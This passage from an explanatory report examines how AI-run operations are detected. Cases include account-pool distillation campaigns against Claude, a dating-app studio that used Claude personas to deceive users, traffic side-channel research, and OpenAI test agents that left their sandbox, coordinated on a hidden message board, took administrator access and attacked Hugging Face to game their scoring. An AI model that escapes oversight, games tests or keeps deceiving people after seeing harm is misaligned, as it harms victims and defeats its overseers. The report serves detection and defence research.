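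Proxy networks complicate linking because one account can carry requests from several customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking those accounts by their shared addresses or cards would identify the reseller, but investigators would still have to separate its customers. In another case, a single account used to help write a grant application for research on pox viruses turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced its logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

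Buying access from a reseller hides an AI-run operation among the reseller's other customers, but it also ties the operation's accounts to those customers' misconduct. A ban on the reseller may therefore remove an operation that nobody had noticed.

### What happened after the bans

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The June letter reported over 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June. In September, Anthropic counted over 151 million between May and July. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Some of the increase may instead be earlier traffic that Anthropic recognised only later. Either way, Anthropic named Alibaba as the operator well before it stopped the traffic.

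Other operators recovered just as easily. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic was still banning connected accounts when it published its report.

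Anthropic could detect these operations, identify many of their accounts and say who ran them, but it was slower to shut them down. This fits the distinction between Ngo's argument about size and Wijk's about persistence. Using thousands of accounts made the campaigns visible, but they kept running because a supplier had more accounts to sell them.

The speed of a ban matters more than the number of accounts banned. Suppose an operation needs 3,500 working accounts at any moment, as Alibaba did at its peak. The operator has to replace 350 accounts a day if each lasts ten days, but 42,000 a day if each lasts two hours.

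According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in less than two hours. It also estimated that proxy networks controlled hundreds of thousands of fake accounts, so many were still available.

The larger change came from making the accounts less useful. Anthropic said that a new classifier had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal it. These defences reduce what each account can collect, so they work even against accounts that nobody has linked. However, they protect only Claude's hidden reasoning, which a fraud ring does not need if it wants Claude to write persuasive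 messages.

Anthropic acknowledged that some developers had to update their software and that the filters may block legitimate requests, though it put the rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 per million legitimate requests. It also said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, so the results describe opponents who had little time to adapt.

Some operators may have moved to other models or providers. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees abandon Claude Fable, which had strong safeguards, for an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. The three security agencies warn that the campaigns spread their traffic over several providers so that no single provider sees all of it, and that the campaigns can switch routes automatically when one closes. The agencies recommend comparing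 activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that pass requests between them. Aurora and Hertha tested this idea with simulated bank payments, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI accounts.

### Other accounts of the campaigns

Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to penalise them. Its totals include only the traffic it recognised, so they can't show what share of split operations escape detection.

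Other American companies describe similar activity in less detail. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Google had disrupted attempts, involving more than 100,000 prompts, to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models.

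OpenAI gave a fuller account on 30 September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company found related activity across more than 15,000 users in a campaign that began in July, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Like Anthropic, OpenAI says it could connect thousands of accounts but identify who was behind only some of the activity. IBTimes UK also repeats a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's new defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. It notes that nobody has published server logs or account records that would let outsiders check these allegations.

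Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June letter when Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Anthropic has also accused SenseTime of buying records of conversations with Claude from resellers.

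China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. That is true of distillation in general, and Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models. But the technique's wide use does not show whether particular companies used false accounts.

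Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese companies and universities had openly described using American models to produce training data, according to the Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The documents give some independent support by making the motive plausible, but they cannot confirm how many accounts anyone opened or how quickly Anthropic found them.

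### The dating-app network GTG-15001

Distillation campaigns use AI accounts to collect data, but in the network Anthropic calls GTG-15001, AI did most of the operation's work. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human company, and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

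Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or about 170,000 a day. If a person could write 500 short messages in a working day, the same output would take around 340 people. Each persona averaged about 36 messages a day, which would not have looked strange for a real user of a dating app.

No outside platform was checking those personas, because the studio owned the apps on which they appeared. The studio was exposed instead through its need for Anthropic accounts, places in Apple's and Google's app stores, and people. It obtained the accounts through Chinese proxy networks and a large number of throwaway organisations, and it gave the apps different internal names so that the stores' checks would not connect them.

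About one profile in four belonged to a real person, recruited to make live video calls and accept social-media follows, which Claude could not do. If that ratio held for the 4,700 personas, the studio still had about 1,600 human workers who could inform on it.

The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In a few cases Claude's reasoning identified harm, such as when a customer described a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Pooled evidence was therefore more useful than judging each conversation separately. Anthropic says its general measures against proxy accounts often disrupt accounts of this kind, so it can remove part of an operation without knowing what the operation does.

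### Opening accounts by hand

In the campaigns against Claude, people decided what to collect and resellers supplied the accounts. Cases of AI agents opening and running accounts themselves have been reported only recently. Besides the Iranian campaign, ChinaTechNews.com describes one by IntelEye, an Israeli company that used a downloadable DeepSeek model to control thousands of social-media accounts. IntelEye's co-founder called it a safety experiment and admitted he should have told the platforms. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts, which it could do without records from a model provider.

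A human group that wanted the same accounts would face many of the same checks. If opening an account by hand takes ten minutes, 5,000 accounts would take about 830 hours, or one week's work for 21 people. That work is tedious but affordable, and using agents saves relatively little. Agents save more when the provider bans accounts quickly. Replacing 42,000 accounts a day by hand would take 875 people working eight hours every day. Agents could do this with far less labour, but they would still need tens of thousands of unused email addresses, phone numbers or payment methods a day, depending on what the provider requires.

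A group of 1,000 human workers already has 1,000 phones, home connections and legal names, most of which have been in ordinary use for years. If each worker opens one account at home, the accounts have little in common except their activity. But the workers are then easy to find if the operation goes wrong, so a criminal group has good reason not to work this way.

An AI workforce of 1,000 worker-equivalents has no phones or homes of its own. Its operator can run it through a single business account, which lets one provider see everything it does, or buy separate identities. Few sellers can supply thousands of identities at a time, and an investigator who recognises one seller's stock can link accounts that have nothing else in common.

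## Network traffic, timing and the likeness of copies

Network traffic may link units that share no card, device or seller. A network operator can look for similar traffic or timing without reading any messages, although encryption limits what it can see. Copies of one model may also produce similar wording and behaviour, which anyone who receives their output can compare.

### What encryption leaves visible

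When an agent sends a request over an encrypted connection, the network operator can still record the addresses at both ends and the size and time of each packet. The operator can often learn the name of the service too, because a computer usually looks up a service's address just before connecting to it.

Sizes survive because the usual encryption methods scramble a message without hiding its length:

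encrypted size = original size + *C*

Here *C* is a small constant. If it is 20 bytes, a 5-byte message becomes 25 bytes and a 9-byte message becomes 29, so an observer can still tell that the second message was four bytes longer.

Security researchers used such records to find criminal software long before AI agents. A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected and controls remotely. *CoCoSpot* describes a way to recognise the connections that carry commands to these computers, partly from the sequence of message lengths. In a test on more than 87,000 command connections from over 20 botnets, the method recognised more than 88%, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If one connection in 10,000 carried botnet commands, about 8% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

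### Grouping machines that behave alike

CoCoSpot learns from labelled examples of known botnets. Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008), in *BotMiner*, wanted to find botnets that nobody had seen before, so they looked for groups of machines that both communicate alike and misbehave alike. Their system watches the edge of a network, such as a university's, and works in five steps:

1. It combines all of a machine's connections to the same outside address and port over a day into one record.
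2. It describes each record by its connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It sorts the values of each measurement into 13 ranges, which gives 52 numbers per record.
3. It groups records with similar numbers. Two machines can land in one group even if they contact different servers.
4. Separately, it notes suspicious actions, such as sending spam or scanning other computers for weaknesses, and groups the machines that perform the same ones.
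5. It compares the traffic groups with the activity groups and gives each machine a score that rises with their overlap.

The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of machines in both groups divided by the number in at least one. SynchroTrap used the same index to compare the actions of two Facebook accounts.

Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone, because many legitimate programs send regular traffic and the activity monitor logged thousands of events a day, including every program download. BotMiner required both, so it wrongly flagged at most nine machines a day, or about 1%, during ten days on a Georgia Tech campus network in late 2007.

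Gu and colleagues also tested it on recordings of eight botnets with between four and 259 machines. They report that it could detect both botnets with central servers and botnets whose machines pass commands among themselves. Some of these tests were easier than real detection would be. For the largest botnet, they recorded only the command traffic and assumed that the activity monitor would have caught the scanning.

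An AI-run operation fits this method less well. Gu and colleagues expected similar traffic because bots run the same pre-programmed routine, and they excluded machines that each receive different commands through different channels. Wijk's separate cells could resemble that excluded case. The prototype also saved work by ignoring traffic to the most popular websites. A similar filter today might discard every connection to a large model provider, which may be the only traffic the agents share. Agents that write fraudulent messages on a dating app don't need to scan or spam anyone, so the activity monitor would have nothing to group.

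### What encrypted model traffic reveals

A connection to a model provider can reveal that someone is using a model, along with some details of the model's answers. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each piece of text as soon as the model writes it, so the sizes and timing of the packets reflect the lengths of the words and how fast the model produced them.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and times are enough to reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these requests with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on these data, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

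Each classifier's score is the average share of its alarms that were correct across all levels of strictness, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier for each model scored between 71% and 100%. Amazon's and Google's models leaked the least. Google's sent many words at a time, which hides the length of each word, but the classifiers also scored low on Amazon's, even though those sent only one or two pieces of text per packet.

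For 17 of the models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of conversations on the target topic with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They warn that this extrapolates from a much smaller test. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms is 100% when the classifier catches 20% of the target conversations, but 10.5% when it catches half. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of those collected, would account for the entire drop. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size cannot rule out an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.13%. At that rate, about 1.5% of alarms would be correct when the classifier caught 20% of the target conversations.

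McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since added text of random length to streamed answers. The network company Cloudflare had already done this after an earlier attack. In a new test on GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, the random text reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or still think the remaining leak is probably no longer a practical risk with current methods. Sending several words at once and inserting fake packets also reduced the leak but did not remove it, and fake packets typically double or triple the traffic.

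An internet provider could in principle use such a classifier to look for machines whose model traffic concerns fraud. But a classifier recognises only the topics it was trained on, and students, journalists and bank staff also ask whether money laundering is legal. The researchers tested single questions, not the long sequences of requests that agents make. They expect longer conversations to leak more, but agents need streaming less than people who read along, because software can wait for a complete answer.

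### How experts rate the traces

If the content of agents' traffic is hard to infer, the traffic's destination may be more useful. *Signals in the Noise* draws on 14 expert interviews to rate 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. It rates each trace on how feasible it is to observe and how valuable it would be for detection. Half of the traces concern traffic, timing or behavioural habits. The others include incident databases, procurement records and conversations users have shared publicly.

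| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Habits in how agents build their infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
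| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

Traffic to model providers rates highly as a detection signal because only a few companies run the most advanced models. An agent that depends on one of these models has to contact its provider at every step of its reasoning. A cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The method rates only medium for feasibility because many lawful programs contact the same addresses. An agent would stand out only if the amount or timing of its traffic were unusual.

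Other interviewees doubted that technical traces could distinguish agents from people. A software engineer called the attempt futile because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people. He or she recommended investigating agents as if they were human suspects. A security engineer said years of work on flagging unusual behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that patterns analysts had drawn up from known threats worked better.

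Three other experts gave reasons to place little value on non-human pace as a sign of an AI-run operation. One described a long contest in which attackers randomise their timing and defenders try to recognise the randomness. Another expected a rogue AI to limit its activity to office hours. The third thought an agent without a deadline might work step by step at an ordinary pace, without intending to deceive anyone.

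All of these ratings are expert judgement. They could not be tested against a confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control, because there was none when *Signals in the Noise* appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The ratings also depend on where the model runs. An agent that runs on its owner's computer but uses a commercial provider's model makes connections that a network operator can see. When a company keeps the whole system inside its own cloud account, outsiders see almost nothing unless the company exposes its records by mistake. A downloaded model running on the owner's hardware leaves almost no outside trace of its reasoning.

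Several interviewees thought local models were not yet a serious concern, because those that fit on consumer hardware reason poorly. But an operation can rent better machines. In the earlier example, 1,000 worker-equivalents running an open model needed only about 17 rented chips. Their requests would go to a cloud company's servers rather than a model provider's, so monitoring the providers' addresses would miss them.

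### Coordinated accounts on Moltbook

The interviews could not show how often tests of timing and similarity are wrong. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, provides some data because people can post there only through AI agents. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for "puppets", coordinated accounts that do not represent independent participants. They flagged an agent if it failed any of four tests.

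| Test | What counts as suspicious | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, each less than a second after the last | 98,504 |
| Content | Nearly identical posts by one agent or a group of agents | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Together the tests flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66%. But very fast posting and repetition are signs of automation, and every account on Moltbook is supposed to be automated. Only the synchrony test requires several agents to act together, and it flagged just 27 agents. The content test can connect agents too, but it also flags a single agent that repeats its own posts.

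Requiring an agent to fail two tests does not solve the problem, because 64,605 agents still do. At least 64,168 of them must have failed both the burst and content tests, since the other two tests flagged only 437 agents between them. If the burst and content tests were independent, about 45,700 agents would have failed both. The larger overlap suggests that they partly detect the same thing, such as a simple program that repeats one message quickly.

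Lu and colleagues inspected 200 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. They did not estimate how many puppets the tests missed, because nobody has a list of all the puppets on Moltbook. The check also does not directly measure how often the tests flag independent agents, but its result implies a minimum rate. If 6% of the 115,232 flagged agents were independent, about 6,900 flags were false alarms. Even if all 59,226 unflagged agents were independent too, the tests would have flagged more than 10% of the independent agents. At that rate, on a site where only one account in 1,000 was a puppet, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

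It may be easier to confirm from an account's posts that the account is automated than that its owner runs other accounts. Linking the accounts requires evidence about the owner, such as a shared login or payment, which the posts may not contain.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied the same site over nine days and flagged far fewer agents, 3,734 of 27,270 (13.7%). It looked for identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered versions of one name, and agents that replied to themselves. A self-reply doesn't show whether a second agent is involved, yet 1,183 agents replied to themselves, equal to almost a third of the total flagged.

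The timing evidence is strongest for a pair of agents called VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness. Both were active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods in which at least one of them was active. Two unrelated agents, each active in 60 of the 1,296 periods in nine days, would share about three by chance, or about eight if both were active only during the same eight hours each day. Similar working hours therefore cannot explain the match, but a similar schedule might, since two agents that unrelated owners had set to post every ten minutes would match perfectly.

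Comparing many pairs of agents can also produce many accidental matches. There are about 372 million ways to pair 27,270 agents, so if one unrelated pair in a million matched by accident, comparing them all would produce about 370 false matches. Zhang and colleagues found 160 matching pairs and do not estimate how many were accidental. They acknowledge that their methods may miss more sophisticated coordination.

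Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. They think the peak comes from owners who run their agents interactively. If so, an observer looking for round-the-clock activity would miss many agents, even if nobody had tried to disguise their timing.

### Bursts on a marketplace for human labour

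On Moltbook, researchers had to use each account's posts to infer how it worked. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, records whether each job offer came through the website or through a programmatic channel, which lets software submit offers directly. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 offers from February 2026, 99 of which came through programmatic channels.

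The researchers sorted the offers in each channel by time and measured the gaps between them. In the programmatic channels, 41.8% of gaps were under a minute, compared with 16.7% on the website. The median gap was four minutes in the programmatic channels and 34 minutes on the website.

The difference is large, but a short gap is weak evidence about any one offer. There were 41 gaps under a minute in the programmatic channels and 34 on the website, so only 55% of these short gaps were in programmatic channels. Programmatic posting was also concentrated in the site's first days. The gaps are between consecutive offers in a channel, so two offers a few seconds apart may come from unrelated accounts.

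The busiest programmatic account posted 20 offers under three display names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between offers. The next four accounts had median gaps of 43 to 112 seconds. Mehta and Deshkumar consider these rates inconsistent with typical manual posting. Without the same measurements for individual website accounts, it is hard to know how often a person with a prepared list of jobs would post as fast.

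Mehta and Deshkumar counted false alarms for detecting abusive offers but not for detecting automation. Their seven rules, based on signs such as requests to create accounts, flagged 52 offers, only one of which was harmless. They wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 offers, so the result may not hold for new ones. They also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms. They note that a person can use a programmatic channel and software can operate the website, so the channel does not prove who or what wrote an offer.

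The text of the offers provided more specific evidence. Two access keys belonged to GroundAssist, a system that hired people to telephone an organisation and send the answers to web addresses that the system's software could read. Unrelated posters would rarely give workers the same return address, but many might post two offers within a minute.

### One operation or one popular model?

Instances in an AI workforce often share a model, agent software and instructions, any of which can give them common habits. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* suggested that agents may prefer certain domain names and cloud providers, and mentioned misplaced emojis in routine system-check messages. The study proposes collecting such habits so that investigators could check suspicious servers for them, but concedes that one anecdote about emojis does not justify much of an analyst's time.

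An experiment by Lu and colleagues gives a better idea of how strongly a model can shape its copies' behaviour. They set up discussion groups in which every agent used the same model, and repeated the test with 22 models. Of the agents' 12 basic personalities, four supported a proposed rule, four opposed it and four were neutral. The rule would have required everyone to state their confidence and number their points.

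Under the same conditions, support for the rule after eight rounds of discussion ranged from almost none of the GLM-5 agents to almost all of the GPT-5.4 agents. The model apparently mattered more than the personalities in these cases. But the agents had read one another's replies, so some of the agreement may have come from persuasion rather than a shared disposition.

Recognising a model's habits narrows the search only to that model's users. Suppose 300,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts use one popular model, and 200 of those belong to a single operation. If an investigator finds one of the 200 and looks for other accounts that use the same model, only 199 of the 299,999 candidates, or 0.07%, would be part of the operation. If the operation's accounts also share an odd phrase from the operator's instructions, and only 50 unrelated accounts use it, then searching for the phrase would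 give 249 candidates, of which 199, or 80%, would be part of the operation.

Errors work the same way. If a model gives the wrong year for a bank's opening, the mistake may appear in the messages of anyone who uses that model, so it is evidence of a common model. If an operator's instructions contain a wrong telephone number for the bank, agents that follow them will repeat it and few other people will, so the wrong number is evidence of common instructions.

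Even identical text can wrongly suggest coordination. Zhang and colleagues say the largest coordinated operation on Moltbook was one message that appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The message was a command to create units of a digital token called CLAW. Separate people who wanted the token might have needed to post the same command, so the repetition may show only that many agents were using one system. A set of 141 agents with numbered versions of the name "coalition_node" is stronger evidence of coordination, because somebody chose that name. The fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests to Claude was a strong link for the same reason.

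Operators may not always leave a common signature for investigators to search for. One interviewee for *Signals in the Noise* said that agents increasingly write custom software for each deployment, so each instance leaves something unique. Copies of a model might still make similar choices when they write that software, but the interviews did not measure how similar those choices are.

### How much more varied is a human team?

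Each member of a human team has their own vocabulary, working hours and typical mistakes. If 50 people run 200 accounts between them, an investigator who recognises one person's writing might connect that person's four accounts. If copies of an agent run all 200 with the same unusual instructions, recognising the writing on a few accounts could expose the whole operation.

Workers in a human fraud ring may copy messages from one script and start their shifts together, which would give an investigator similar text and timing to search for. AI agents with separate tasks and instructions might have less in common than those workers.

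People who write with an AI model take on some of its habits. A cybersecurity practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* expected mixed human and AI work to become the norm in cyber operations. He added that incident response teams do not record whether AI took part, because knowing this does not help them stop the attack. Until they record it, there will be few real cases for measuring whether copies of an agent are easier to link than people doing the same work.

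## How long real agent-run intrusions went unnoticed

For a few intrusions, investigators know that AI agents did most of the work and have published enough dates to estimate how long the intrusions went unnoticed. The best documented is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed within two and a half days of the agents entering its production systems, the servers that run its public services. OpenAI, which was running them, took about nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

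### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test.

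The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes the summary of the Hugging Face account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's research systems | A team inside OpenAI |
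| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious network activity to the hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, on another company's machines | No known observer |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production server | No known observer |
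| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who ran the agents | The public |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the intrusion | The public |

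Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning four and a half days, but the agents were inside its production systems for only the last 58 hours. It noticed them in less than 58 hours, because that period also includes its staff's response time. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

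The attack was slowing down before it ended. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' test runs stopped early on 12 July, though they don't know why. So Hugging Face's defences were probably not the only reason the intrusion was so short.

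### What Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and connections among several of them revealed the attack. noze names two of the alert sources: a tool that monitors running programs and a system that collects security logs from across the company. Project Aurora similarly combined weak evidence, but from many banks, whereas Hugging Face already held all the records it needed to find this intrusion.

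Hugging Face's system did not mark the resulting alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said this mistake delayed its response. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

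Sources disagree about what went wrong. noze writes that nobody connected the alerts while the attack was running, but Hugging Face says that connecting them exposed the attack. Hugging Face is closer to the events, and its account fits the report that an alert fired but had too low a priority.

The agents did little visible damage that might have drawn attention sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed, and quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that the agents only simulated their destructive commands to cloud services. Failed attempts still leave records, so a persistent intruder gives a defender more chances to notice. But Hugging Face warned that AI agents also increase the amount of evidence that people have to interpret.

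The agents had also encoded much of what they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran a downloadable model on its own machines and finished the work in hours, which it says would usually take days.

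Hugging Face could stop the 700 agents without linking them to one another, because they had all attacked its systems and it could treat their actions as a single intrusion. The recovered actions average only about 25 per attacking agent, so if each agent had attacked a different company, each victim would have had far less evidence.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave several times before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders found the message board and the test behind it. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

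On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it became unavailable. The investigation that followed revealed that agents had given themselves an administrator's account about nine days earlier. The volume of the agents' work had drawn attention, which directly supports Ngo's claim that rogue agents become more detectable as they gain labour. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight and had a new message board by that afternoon.

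OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand in early July how significant the message board was. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, emphasise the company's admission that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response. OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour but had not understood how many agents were involved or what they might do next.

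Part of the problem was that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff and applied it much less to research tests. This monitoring used AI to check the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI designed that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and has not said how many false alarms it would produce among millions of ordinary test runs.

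When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's inquiry to 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July.

The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence for days, but they identified the operator only when they compared what they had.

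Stopping the agents took longer than recognising them. OpenAI began ending the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its systems 16 days earlier, but it had no control over agents running at OpenAI.

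Even with OpenAI's cooperation, it took Wijk and colleagues six days at the company and about $400,000 worth of AI to study the message board and some 1,300 transcripts and understand what had happened.

### Espionage and smaller incidents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002, which it disclosed that November. A group linked to China had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. As the model's provider, Anthropic could see activity directed at many victims, who might each have noticed only their own part. The campaign's start date is not public, so we can't tell how long Anthropic took to notice it.

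In another case, one person used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. The unsigned wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* reports that Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The entry is a weak source, but it describes work that would previously have needed a team, so the case is relevant to the comparison with human groups.

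Two smaller cases took months to become known. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this became known only in August. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. A company may notice a breach well before it tells the public, so the disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long the breach went unnoticed.

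### Human intruders

The usual measure for intrusions by people is dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

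Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network equipment that ordinary security tools do not monitor. Some attackers used AI in 2025, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider it the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant's figures are therefore a reasonable baseline for human-run intrusions.

| Case | Scale | Time to notice | Who noticed |
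|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | About 700 agents, one main victim | Under 2.5 days | The victim |
| The same agents, from OpenAI's side | About 1,200 agents on the message board | About 9 days to link them to the intrusion | The operator |
| Mexican government | One person with two AI services, nine targets | Unknown; the campaign ran for about seven weeks | A security company |
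| Medicare portal | One agent, one target | At most one to three months | Unclear |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Three organisations | At most two to four months for the earliest breach | Anthropic disclosed it |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets | Unknown | The model provider |
| All intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Varied | Median of 14 days | The victim in 52% of cases |
| Espionage cases among them | Varied | Median of 122 days | Not given separately |

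Hugging Face detected its intrusion much faster than the median victim. But agents can do more in a day than a person can, so the number of days before detection may not be a fair comparison. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

A rough calculation shows how much the unit matters. Suppose a human intruder can make one attempt a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day. The roughly 12,700 actions recovered from 11 July onwards would then equal about 26 days of one person's work. A lone intruder who worked on ten of Mandiant's 14 days would have done ten days' work, and a team of five would have done 50. By this measure, Hugging Face's agents did more work before detection than the lone intruder but less than the team. The estimate favours the agents, because a skilled person might have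 skipped many of the failed attempts.

### Were the larger operations found sooner?

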